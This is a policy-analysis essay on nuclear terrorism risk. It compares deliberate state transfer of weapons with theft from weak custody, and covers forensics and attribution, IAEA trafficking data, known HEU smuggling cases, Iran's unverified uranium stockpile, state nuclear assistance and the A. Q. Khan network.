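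The victim might also be afraid to retaliate, because a government that can give away a nuclear weapon may well have others. Levi expects Japan and South Korea to urge restraint after an attack with a North Korean bomb, since they would suffer most if Pyongyang struck back. Leah cites the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence of American resolve, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Iraq also had not carried out the September 11 attacks, and a government that expects to be punished whether or not it is guilty has less reason to refuse terrorists a weapon.

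### What nuclear forensics can and cannot show

Nuclear forensics is the scientific analysis of nuclear material, or of debris from an explosion, to determine its origin. Material is easiest to analyse when police seize it before anyone uses it. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, US laboratories have analysed seized uranium and plutonium and reported their composition and how long ago they were last chemically separated. Debris from an unknown bomb is much harder to interpret, and officials would be demanding answers immediately. It can still help to identify the source of the material and, as The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* notes, offer clues about the design of the device.

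Analysts can identify a source from these measurements only if they can compare them with a database of "signatures", the characteristics of material from particular reactors and enrichment plants. Levi, drawing on several expert reviews, describes the gaps in these databases as a fundamental limit on American capabilities. Filling the gaps would require other governments to share information about their stocks.

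A match can show where the material was made, but not whether a government gave it away or a guard stole it. The producer may not even have been the last owner, since reactors in many countries have run on uranium that another country enriched.

Lieber and Press say that their argument doesn't depend on forensics. They say governments have identified terrorists mainly through intercepted calls, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. This is a fair reply when the suspect is a long-standing sponsor with known contacts. It works less well for a sale to strangers or a theft, where there may be no relationship to discover and the material itself may be the best evidence. Lieber and Press also rely on physical evidence when they consider a sponsor who claims that the terrorists stole from another country's stocks. They say experts could determine the material's origin without much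 difficulty.

Forensics is most useful against North Korea, where the list of sponsors offers the least help. Levi explains that the United States gained access to the main known North Korean nuclear site and to information from international inspections. It also collected debris from North Korea's 2006 test. The main difficulty is that investigators would have to rule out other countries with reactors of the same design.

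The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) reports that forensic techniques have improved and analysis has become faster since 2010, but also describes organisational setbacks and a danger that American capabilities will atrophy.

Analysts also disagree about how officials should talk about forensics. Lieber and Press want them to stop complaining in public that it is weak, because an enemy may conclude that he can attack anonymously. Levi agrees that perceptions matter and suggests tracing even small amounts of smuggled material and publishing the results. But he warns against overselling forensics. If the public believes that its government can always identify the source of a bomb, a president will face enormous pressure to retaliate quickly, perhaps against the wrong country.

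### Desperate regimes and disobedient officers

Deterrence depends on a leader having something to lose. Bunn and others who rank weak custody as a greater risk than deliberate transfer allow for exceptions, and the clearest is a regime that expects to fall whatever it does.

American intelligence agencies considered this case before the invasion of Iraq, in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes completed in October 2002. They wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, but did not think he had a nuclear weapon yet. King (2003), in *Key Judgments*, placed the declassified parts in the Congressional Record.

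The analysts thought that Iraq was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for now, because exposure would give Washington a stronger case for war. If Saddam believed that an attack threatening his regime was imminent or unavoidable, they thought he would probably attempt secret attacks on American soil, possibly for revenge, but they expected him to use his own special forces or intelligence officers. He might turn to al-Qaeda, which had a worldwide reach, only if he was "sufficiently desperate", and help it carry out a chemical or biological attack as his "last chance to exact vengeance". The analysts had low confidence in their ability to judge whether he would do this.

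In a letter to the Senate Intelligence Committee that month, the CIA (2002) released part of a closed hearing in which a senior intelligence official testified that Saddam was unlikely to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. If the United States attacked first, the official thought the chance that Saddam would respond with chemical or biological weapons was "pretty high". That answer covered any use of the weapons, including on the battlefield, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a transfer. The CIA added that the danger would grow as Iraq's arsenal did, which helped the administration's case.

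Bush, by contrast, said that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to give terrorists a biological or chemical weapon, and that an alliance with them could let it attack America "without leaving any fingerprints". NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite* pointed out in 2003 that he said this without mentioning that his analysts expected such an attack only if Saddam thought he could no longer prevent an invasion. The analysts thought Iraq was holding back because it feared its role would be discovered.

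If the analysts were right, a war to prevent a transfer would create the conditions in which a transfer was most likely. The invasion did not test their judgement, because Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons to transfer.

Lieber and Press partly address the case of the desperate leader by arguing that someone who no longer cares about retaliation can attack directly, without having to trust terrorists. The analysts' expectation that Saddam would use his own operatives supports this. But they also saw a reason for him to use al-Qaeda that was unrelated to anonymity, which was that it could reach targets his own operatives might not. A regime that had a weapon and a grudge but no good way to deliver the weapon might transfer it even if it knew everyone would find out.

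Bunn's 5 percent figure is therefore best read as an average over very different situations. It may be too high for a secure government in peacetime and far too low for one under invasion.

The same problem affects what the United States should threaten. Litwak proposes telling North Korea that a deliberate transfer could lead Washington to overthrow the regime by non-nuclear means. Levi would keep that possibility as a deterrent but advises against carrying it out. After one explosion, North Korean leaders might know where other transferred weapons were, and they would have no reason to help if they were about to lose power. He recommends strong conventional attacks on targets the regime values, while sparing enough of them that the threat of further attacks still gives it a reason to cooperate.

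Officers who act without orders are a different exception. In *Beyond Crises* (2012), Bunn discusses how nuclear states can lose control during political turmoil. In one episode, soldiers used cannon fire to dig a trench in a runway and scare off a crowd so they could fly nuclear weapons out before armed gangs arrived. In another, it was unclear which generals the people holding a nuclear device would obey. Press accepts that a bomb could reach a rogue commander if the Iranian regime collapsed, but says this differs from the intentional transfer he and Lieber studied.

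An unauthorised sale of a weapon is insider theft rather than a deliberate transfer by the state. A threat to destroy the government may do little to deter an officer who would make such a sale, especially if he wants the government to fall, so better custody is the more direct protection.

### Holding a state liable for a stolen weapon

Because outsiders may be unable to tell a theft from a deliberate transfer, some analysts would ignore intent. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (Corr, 2005) proposes a "negligence doctrine" under which the United States should retaliate against a state if it can establish that terrorists used that state's material, even if they stole it. The doctrine targets the state because terrorists are hard to punish, while a state's location is known.

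Corr compares this with the American law of negligent entrustment, under which a person who gives a gun or car to someone he knows is incompetent is liable for the resulting harm. The comparison is imperfect because a government that suffers a theft has not handed anything over. A closer parallel would be a gun owner who leaves a loaded weapon in an unlocked house.

A government that underpays its guards or postpones repairing a fence is making a choice, and under the doctrine the prospect of punishment would discourage that choice. Allison raised this possibility in 2008, when he asked whether leaders would work harder to prevent theft if they expected to be held responsible for stolen weapons. The doctrine would also remove theft as an excuse, since a sponsor who blamed a thief would still face retaliation.

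American policy moved some way towards this. In October 2006, after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon, Bush said he would hold the country accountable for any transfer. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state "supporting or enabling" terrorist efforts to get weapons of mass destruction. Levi reads "enabling" as leaving room to punish an accidental loss. Joseph Biden, then a senator, had been more explicit in 2007, including countries that wilfully neglected to secure their weapons or material. Litwak notes that the official phrase, "fully accountable", is deliberately vague and does not commit the United States to retaliate.

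Levi opposes applying the doctrine to Russia and Pakistan, the countries whose nuclear security worried its supporters most. He doesn't believe the United States would attack Russia over a theft, and he thinks economic or political penalties would be too weak to matter much. Both countries also have terrorist enemies of their own. He sees little reason why the threat of American sanctions after an explosion in Washington would persuade their leaders to improve security if the danger of a nuclear explosion in Moscow or Islamabad does not.

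The threat of retaliation could also weaken custody. Foreign experts who help improve security need access to sensitive sites, and what they learn there could later help investigators trace stolen material. A government that fears retaliation therefore has a reason to keep them out.

Levi's most troubling objection is that the threat of punishment could discourage a government from reporting a theft. The government that discovers the loss is best placed to raise the alarm, but doing so reveals whose material it was. Suppose that reporting a theft would cut the chance of an explosion from 50 to 20 percent, and that investigators would have a 30 percent chance of tracing the material if the government stayed silent. The government would then face a 15 percent risk of punishment if it stayed silent (0.5 × 0.3) and a 20 percent risk if it reported the theft. If it cared only about avoiding punishment,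 it would stay silent, even though that would make an explosion two and a half times as likely.

With these invented numbers, honesty becomes the safer choice once the chance of tracing the material exceeds 40 percent. The strength of Levi's objection therefore depends on attribution. Lieber and Press's 97 percent is the rate for identifying attackers, so it doesn't show how often investigators could trace stolen material to its owner. Levi judged that American ability to do this was relatively poor for Russia and Pakistan.

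Levi thinks the doctrine suited North Korea much better, and he accepts a version of it there. North Korean leaders would gain less by hiding a theft, and if they could escape retaliation by showing that a transfer was unauthorised, they could use that as an excuse for a deliberate one. Levi would therefore threaten retaliation in either case, with a milder response if they gave a warning that helped to stop the attack.

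Levi thinks a doctrine of punishing only governments that fail to report a theft would be too hard to administer, because outsiders would have to prove that officials knew about the loss in time. He would instead rule out any retaliation against most countries and ask allies to do the same, since Russia, for example, might still stay silent about a theft if France reserved the right to punish it.

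Governments could still penalise bad custody before anything goes missing. Levi suggests making sales of sensitive nuclear technology to Russia, and of military equipment to Pakistan, depend on each country's security standards. Morgan, in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, favours an international legal framework that gives every state specific duties, which he thinks would also strengthen deterrence against those who help terrorists. These penalties are smaller than the threat of war, but a government can impose them for a lapse such as a broken fence. If a partner has promised not to punish a state for a loss, the state gains nothing by hiding one.

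## The record of stolen and missing nuclear material

Unlike deliberate transfer to terrorists, theft of nuclear material has left a record. Police have seized uranium, courts have tried smugglers, and governments have reported losses to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. These cases show that theft happens, but they provide much less evidence about how often material goes missing or whether a thief could find a terrorist to buy it.

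### What the IAEA counts

The IAEA set up its Incident and Trafficking Database in 1995 and later widened it to cover any nuclear or other radioactive material outside regulatory control. The agency's March 2026 figures include 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The IAEA sorts the incidents by intent, and Nuclear Engineering International gives the totals.

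| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Unknown | 1,120 | 24% |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Even the 359 incidents in the first row mostly have little to do with bombs. According to an earlier IAEA fact sheet (2019), that group includes scams, in which the seller may have no radioactive material. Only 14 percent of all incidents in the database involved nuclear material, and that category includes natural uranium and thorium, which cannot fuel a bomb without further processing. Most of the rest involved items such as hospital and industrial radiation sources or contaminated scrap metal.

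The same caution applies to the figures on theft. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts, almost 55 percent of them during authorised transport. In the past decade the share was nearly 70 percent. But most of the stolen or lost items were radiation sources used in industry and medicine, which thieves may take for their resale or scrap value. The transport figure is a good reason to guard shipments, but it is weak evidence of where a thief would go for HEU, and the best-known HEU thefts took place at fixed sites.

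### How much of it could make a bomb

UN News' *Illicit trafficking in radioactive materials rose substantially from 2003-2004* (September 2005) reported 18 confirmed cases of trafficking in HEU or plutonium since 1993. That total has since shrunk, even though police made further seizures in Georgia in 2006 and 2010 and in Moldova in 2011.

| Period covered | HEU | Plutonium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
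| 1993–2004 | – | – | 18 |
| 1993–2005 | – | – | 16 |
| 1993–2014 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 1993–2018 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 1993–2019 | 12 | 2 | 14 |

The second row comes from the IAEA's 2006 announcement, the third from Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, and the last, the latest breakdown, from Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. The IAEA had regrouped all its incidents under new definitions by 2017 and warns against comparing the figures before and after, so the decline does not show that any material was recovered. It had already revised the total once by 2006. Other counts use other definitions. A joint American and Russian assessment in 2011, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites, lists 20 confirmed cases of theft or loss, whether or not anyone tried to sell the material.

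By the end of 2018, the IAEA had also recorded four incidents involving HEU or plutonium whose purpose it could not determine, and 19 that it judged unconnected with trafficking, such as incidents in which HEU was found in scrap metal. Together with the 14 trafficking cases, these make 37 incidents, about 1 percent of all incidents in the database at the time.

The quantities are small too. In *Illicit Trafficking*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, puts the total from nearly 20 known cases at almost 20 kilograms. The IAEA's benchmark for a nuclear device is 25 kilograms of HEU, so all of it combined would fall short of one bomb. Most seizures involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994.

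That is reassuring only if police have found most of what thieves took. In some cases, the seized material appeared to be a sample from a larger stock. Bunn and colleagues also mention a 1998 attempt to steal 18.5 kilograms of HEU from a Russian facility, which might have been nearly enough for a bomb, depending on its enrichment.

### Three thefts and their missing customers

The first known thief of weapons-grade material was Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Top Ten Cases of Nuclear Thefts Gone Wrong*, he took 1.5 kilograms of uranium in 1992 from the Russian research institute where he worked. He already had access to the material, so he did not need to use force. The theft took five months, which suggests that the institute kept poor records, since an accurate inventory in any of those months should have shown the growing shortage. The IAEA's totals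 exclude his theft because they start in 1993.

In 1993 someone stole 4.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for a substantial part of a bomb, from the Sevmorput naval shipyard in Russia. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*, the case came to light when a naval officer asked a colleague about potential customers for nuclear material and the colleague reported him. Investigators followed the tip to two other officers and the missing uranium, which the group was still trying to sell.

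World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports latest trafficking statistics* relays the agency's finding that most HEU and plutonium trafficking seems to have started with a seller who wanted money but had no buyer lined up. When buyers did appear, they were often police. In 1994, undercover German officers posed as buyers in two operations, recovering less than a gram of HEU in Landshut and more than 360 grams of plutonium in the other.

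In 2011, police in Moldova arrested six people who had allegedly tried to sell at least a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium to undercover officers, according to The Daily Beast's *Uranium Smuggling Arrests in Moldova Revive Security Debate* (2011). The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the group wanted 23 million euros for a larger quantity, about a third of what a crude weapon requires. Nobody knew whether the group had that much, but prosecutors believed that members still at large held one kilogram in another country.

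The rest of the case is more worrying. Bunn and colleagues say that the smugglers claimed to have nine kilograms of HEU and access to plutonium, and that a real buyer from Sudan was trying to buy the material. One smuggler's apartment contained papers offering armoured personnel carriers and helicopters. Moldovan police believed that the ringleader, a retired Russian colonel, had escaped. This weakens Bunn's 2006 generalisation that no known smuggling case had come close to a genuine sale. It doesn't show that a terrorist group was about to get a bomb, since the amount on offer was too small and may not have existed.

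Laboratories traced the Moldovan sample to Russian enrichment plants. It closely resembled HEU that police had seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001. An American intelligence official told the Center for Public Integrity (2015) that a cache of weapons-grade material had been out of official custody since the mid-1990s, was probably outside Russia by then, and might have changed hands several times. Investigators had wanted to catch the thief and the final buyer but had seen only middlemen.

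If the official is right, the material in the three seizures may all have come from one theft. Counting them separately would exaggerate how often custody failed, and the 2011 arrests would be evidence of bad security in the 1990s rather than in 2011.

### Terrorists are missing from the thefts

The public record contains no confirmed theft of HEU or plutonium instigated by terrorists, but terrorists have looked for ways to get nuclear weapons. Bunn and colleagues report that al-Qaeda tried in 2002 and 2003 to buy three objects in Saudi Arabia that it believed were Russian nuclear weapons. In 2001 the Russian general in charge of guarding nuclear weapons confirmed that terrorist teams had twice scouted storage sites whose locations were secret.

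In a more recent case in Belgium, police found in November 2015 that Islamic State operatives involved in the Paris attacks had spent hours filming the home of a senior official at a nuclear research centre that held a substantial amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU). The operatives may have planned to kidnap the official or his family and force him to let them into the centre, but investigators could not establish their aim. A plan to sabotage the centre or steal material for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactivity, would also explain the filming.

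Some thieves have stolen nuclear material without having a terrorist buyer, and some terrorists have looked for a supplier. For weak custody to lead to an attack, the two would have to find each other. Bunn's illustrative success rates for theft and the black market are guesses about how often that would happen. The seizure record can establish only that there is a supply of stolen material.

### What police catch, and what they don't

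Seizures could overstate or understate theft. They understate it if competent thieves with customers escape the police, as Bunn allows. The IAEA's 14 cases of trafficking in weapons-usable material would imply a true total of 28 if police intercept half of all such trafficking, and 140 if they intercept a tenth. Nobody knows the fraction, since the IAEA says it does not know how many sales have succeeded, and the 2011 American and Russian assessment warned that some thefts may have gone undetected.

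Governments report incidents voluntarily, so the record also omits any they choose not to report. In 2025 only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any incidents, though many of the others may have had none. Bunn and colleagues blame the lack of thorough investigations on competing political interests among Russia, the United States and the countries where police made recent seizures.

Other features of the record make the problem look larger. Undercover officers who offer millions of euros create demand that might not otherwise exist, and may tempt someone to steal. Smugglers exaggerate their stocks to attract buyers. In Tengen, Germany, police found six grams of plutonium at the home of a man already serving time for counterfeiting. It was mixed with mercury, broken glass and brush bristles, and Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* suggests it may have been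 part of a scam involving "red mercury", a mythical bomb ingredient.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Reports of uncontrolled material rose between 2003 and 2005, when governments were installing more radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards. The total for all incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025 because states reported older cases late. The IAEA classed only three of the 147 incidents in 2024 as likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

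Besides the biases that affect the total number of thefts, another affects the comparison between theft and deliberate transfer. A state that discovers a theft has some reason to tell the IAEA, whereas a state that gave a terrorist group uranium would keep quiet. The database relies on governments' own reports, so the absence of such transfers from it is weak evidence that none has happened. The better evidence is that intelligence agencies and defectors have not exposed one either, though that evidence also has gaps.

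### Do security and corruption make a difference?

HEU thefts are too rare for statistical analysis, so Early, Fuhrmann and Li (2013), in *Atoms for Terror?*, studied which countries were more vulnerable to lesser nuclear and radiological terrorism from 1992 to 2006. They expected a large nuclear programme to raise the risk because it gives terrorists more material to steal and more sites to attack, and makes an attack more damaging. They expected good security and low corruption to reduce the risk. The data supported both expectations.

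The result on corruption fits the seizure cases. Smirnov and the Sevmorput officers belonged to the organisations that were supposed to protect the uranium, so they did not have to overcome the guards. Where officials take bribes, stronger physical security may only increase the bribe a thief has to pay.

Countries with large programmes may have more sites, and so more chances of having a poorly secured one. That would reconcile the finding on programme size with Bunn's view that the tonnage at a site matters little, because terrorists will choose the weakest site.

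The study can't settle the ranking, though. Its incidents were not catastrophic, and they included attacks on facilities as well as attempts to get material. Frightening people with a stolen radiation source is also much easier than getting a bomb. Countries with little corruption tend to differ from others in wealth and police quality, and a statistical comparison can only partly separate these influences. The study does support the weaker claim that custody affects nuclear and radiological terrorism, which someone who thinks terrorists are very determined might have doubted.

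### How well states guard their stocks now

Custody is hard to measure directly, because a site that published its weaknesses would help thieves. NTI instead scores countries on conditions such as their regulations, the strength of their regulators, their rules for staff and their participation in international agreements. The scores therefore reflect a country's procedures more than how well its sites would withstand an attempted theft.

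The Nuclear Security Index published in September (NTI, 2026) reports that nuclear security has deteriorated sharply in the two countries with the largest stocks, Russia and the United States. Between them they have 79 percent of all weapons-usable material. Russia's score fell mainly because it suspended important international cooperation and produced more weapons-usable material. The American score fell by more than any country's ever has between editions, mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, lost its independence. The United States has also suspended cooperation.

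Neither fall means that thieves have been getting in. The American commission does not run security at nuclear weapons sites, so its troubles are weak evidence about the guards there. Russia's government chose to make more material, which gives its guards more to protect but is not a lapse on their part. The end of cooperation may matter most for judging custody. Bunn concluded in 2009 that Russia had repaired most of its worst gaps, and foreign specialists who worked at Russian sites could see some of the repairs. With that work suspended, outsiders are less able to check whether the improvements have lasted.

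NTI also found that measures against insiders, including staff vetting, remain weak or absent. *Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2024) reports that in the previous edition of the index, published in 2023, 25 of 47 countries and areas with nuclear facilities did not require staff to report suspicious behaviour. Thirty-one did not require the full set of drug tests, background checks and psychological assessments. These gaps are troubling because known thieves such as Smirnov had authorised access.

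By 2018, 32 countries and Taiwan had eliminated all their weapons-usable material, which is more permanent protection than guarding it. But 22 countries still had at least a kilogram, and about 85 facilities were still using HEU, 56 of them in Russia. In its 2026 index, NTI identifies 12 countries that are improving security at home and helping others, while stocks of separated plutonium continue to grow in countries that reprocess spent reactor fuel.

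NTI adds that war or violent conflict now affects dozens of countries with nuclear facilities. Rules and staff checks matter less when a site is under bombardment, and Iran has become the most serious example.

### Iran's missing inventory

Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent normally used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said this stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

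IAEA inspectors last verified the stock that month. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, so inspectors had missed about seventeen by mid-November 2026. Fighting resumed in February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and wound down in April without a settlement. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope*.

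On 13 November 2026 the IAEA circulated another report to its members. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors could locate neither the uranium enriched to 60 percent nor 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out diversion. Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that the agency did not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station but not the bombed sites.

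Three days later, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would stay out of those sites until the war ended permanently (Gulf News, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access on 19 November (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

Much of Iran's uranium may well still be in place. Winkie's *Iran's nuclear stockpile*, a CNN explainer from June 2026, says American intelligence concluded that the 2025 strikes buried much of it at Isfahan without destroying it. But Iran could have moved some before the strikes. Eric Brewer, a nuclear materials expert at NTI, points out that even a cooperative Iran might say it could not account for 100 kilograms because it had been blown up, and nobody would ever know whether this was true.

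Grossi estimates that 100 kilograms would be enough for about two bombs. If that much were missing, the bombing might have destroyed it, or the government might have hidden it for its own weapon. A guard or scientist might have stolen it during the fighting, which would be leakage, or the government might have given it to an allied group, which would be deliberate transfer. An inventory normally narrows these possibilities by showing when the material went missing and who had access at the time. After a year and a half without checks, even a full count might show only that some material was missing.

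Iran's HEU is probably still a gas, which a bomb-maker would have to convert into metal, so it would be less useful to a small group than the HEU metal in some other stocks. Iran has far more use for it. There is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb, and no public evidence of a transfer to terrorists. However, the American analysts who studied Iraq in 2002 thought a regime was most likely to arm terrorists when it believed its enemies were about to overthrow it, and Iran's leaders have more reason than most to fear being overthrown.

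Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day. Iran now says it can't resume normal monitoring while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It accuses Washington and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and it objected when the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its programme. These complaints would suit a government with something to hide, but one would also expect them from a government that thinks an inspector's report could help select the next target. Levi similarly warned that fear of retaliation could make states keep foreign security experts away.

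## When states have passed on weapons technology

No government is known to have given a nuclear weapon or weapons-usable material to a terrorist group, but governments have repeatedly helped other governments develop nuclear weapons. France helped Israel, the Soviet Union helped China, and China then helped Pakistan. The case for ranking weak custody as a greater risk than deliberate transfer is therefore much weaker when the concern is new nuclear states rather than nuclear terrorism.

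Boureston and Russell point out in *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* that all nine of today's nuclear-armed states got people, information, equipment or technology from elsewhere. They count relatively few transfers between established allies and say that many programmes depended on stolen knowledge and illegally acquired materials.

### How often states have helped each other

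Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, studied these transfers systematically in two articles and a 2010 book, *Exporting the Bomb*. He counts what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which includes help with designing and building nuclear weapons, the supply of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. He excludes help to countries that already have nuclear weapons, as well as research and power reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges, and the aircraft and missiles that could deliver a bomb.

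*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) lists twelve countries that received help with nuclear weapons technology between 1945 and 2000, and six that supplied it. Kroenig requires at least two sources for each case.

| Supplier | Recipients | Number |
|---|---|---|
| France | Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Egypt | 5 |
| China | Pakistan, Iran, Algeria | 3 |
| Pakistan | Iran, Libya, North Korea | 3 |
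| Soviet Union | China | 1 |
| Italy | Iraq | 1 |
| West Germany | Brazil | 1 |

That makes 14 pairs of supplier and recipient, or a new one about every three years from 1958 to 1997. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* takes the same figure from Kroenig's book.

Not all 14 cases were attempts by one government to arm another. France's help to Japan counts because the plant could produce plutonium for weapons, although Japan has never built a nuclear weapon. Kroenig lists only Israel, Pakistan and Libya as having definitely received a weapon design. By 2000, three of the twelve recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The list is good evidence that states share dangerous technology on purpose, but weaker evidence that they want the recipient to have a bomb.

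### Why they do it

In *Exporting the Bomb*, a short version of his argument for the Cato Institute, Kroenig (2010) says he thinks countries pass on nuclear technology for strategic reasons, and he rejects the common view that poor countries sell it because they need the money. If a country could invade its neighbour and the neighbour gets the bomb, it can no longer intervene there or make credible threats, and it may be drawn into nuclear crises nearby. A country too weak to invade anyone doesn't face these losses, and it may gain if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

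He expects a state to be more likely to help when:

- it is weak relative to the recipient, so that the recipient's bomb would not constrain it much;
- it shares an enemy with the recipient;
- it does not depend on a superpower for protection, and so can ignore a superpower's objections.

Kroenig (2009) tested these ideas on his data in an article also titled *Exporting the Bomb*. He found that such strategic factors best predicted assistance, and he found no support for economic motives.

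China's reported help to Pakistan in the 1980s is one of the clearest examples. Both countries saw India as a rival. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing the Hype* (2010), a summary of a discussion between Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright, China supplied a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough HEU for two bombs. Kroenig adds that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. If these reports are right, a government voluntarily handed over the material that custody is meant to protect. This doesn't refute Bunn, whose argument concerns terrorists, but his assumption that states will not give the material away cannot be extended to transfers between allies.

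The Soviet Union's help to China fits the theory less well, because a superpower was arming a large neighbour. Kroenig explains it by their common enemy, the United States. After the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, Moscow feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China to be able to deter one.

Analysts suspect North Korea more often than any other supplier of exporting for cash. It may have helped Syria build a nuclear reactor between 2001 and 2007, when Israel bombed the site. Kroenig does not count this case because his data stop in 2000 and his definition excludes reactors. He says that some people have asked whether North Korea also offered Syria a way to separate plutonium, but that there is no firm evidence it did. Leaving the case out follows his rules, but it removes possible support for the economic explanation he rejects. His own theory gives another reason for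 concern. Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets* quotes him as saying that North Korea may be more willing to export partly because it has no powerful protector to antagonise.

The theory also implies that the United States, which can send troops almost anywhere, should oppose new nuclear states even among its friends. It has mostly done so. Dalton (2026) traces the policy to an essay in which an official named Foster questioned whether "proliferation could be controlled as selectively as we might like". CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes how debate about letting allies acquire the bomb resumed in 2026, partly because Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, had discussed the idea in his earlier writing. Colby has since said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" it. Letting an ally build a bomb differs from giving it one, but in both cases the government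 decides that the recipient is safe enough.

### How far to trust the data

In Kroenig's main model, a country that has received sensitive assistance is about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as a similar country that hasn't. When he compares only closely matched countries, the figure rises to about thirteen times.

Those multiples depend on three countries. Kroenig reports that the result holds if any one of China, Israel and Pakistan is removed, but becomes statistically insignificant if any two are. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler say in *Replication data for: Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation* that the effect disappears with broader measures of a state's own capabilities. This objection is plausible because a country with engineers and heavy industry is more attractive to suppliers and would also get further without help. It affects the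 claim that assistance works but not the evidence that states provide it.

Kroenig thinks that few cases are missing from the record, because a weapons programme is hard to hide and secret transfers usually come to light within a few years. That is reasonable for an enrichment plant, but it would be much less reassuring for a single weapon handed to a small group, because the group would not need a plant.

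The coding decision that matters most concerns Pakistan, the supplier in three of the 14 pairs. Kroenig says that its transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea were state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term", and that heads of state and army chiefs actively supported them. Several people who have studied the transfers disagree with him over the role of A. Q. Khan.

### The Khan network

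Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972 but, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*, made almost no progress until Abdul Qadeer Khan arrived at the end of 1975. Khan had been working in the Netherlands, where he learned about the centrifuges that the European fuel consortium Urenco used to enrich uranium, and he took the plans home. Albright says the Dutch, like the Germans and the Chinese, were lax about protecting dangerous technology at the time.

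Pakistan lacked the industry to make everything in the plans, so Khan set up a network to buy parts abroad. Mark Fitzpatrick, a nonproliferation specialist, says the state authorised and funded this buying but gave Khan great freedom in how he did it. Fitzpatrick also says at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did business with Khan. Albright thinks most of the companies involved didn't know what they were contributing to.

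*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), an article in The Washington Quarterly, identifies Iran as Khan's first major customer, in 1987, when relations between Iran and Pakistan were briefly improving. The Carnegie Endowment summary says Khan offered Iran 2,000 centrifuges and Iran bought only a few. Iran also received designs, components and what Press Trust of India's *A Q Khan's nuke technology helps Iran* (2007) calls an "address book" of suppliers. In 1989 one of Khan's associates tried to sell designs to South Africa, whose government thought the price was too high. An offer to Iraq followed in 1990. North Korea got centrifuges, parts and designs. Libya placed the largest order, for an enrichment plant with 6,000 centrifuges, a factory to make more of them, and a weapon design. A 2009 State Department statement, quoted in The Dispatch (2021), called this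 "one stop shopping" for countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran, but their governments did little. By 2000 the Americans and British knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and they had infiltrated the network thoroughly enough to follow one cargo from the factory. They had it intercepted in 2003 aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. Libya gave up its programme. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Clary (2004), in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, quotes him as saying the activities "were invariably initiated at my behest".

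Few members of A.Q. Khan's network went to prison, and Khan himself received only a light punishment. In 2007, House members held a hearing, *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart*, on whether the network had shut down or was still operating under new leaders.

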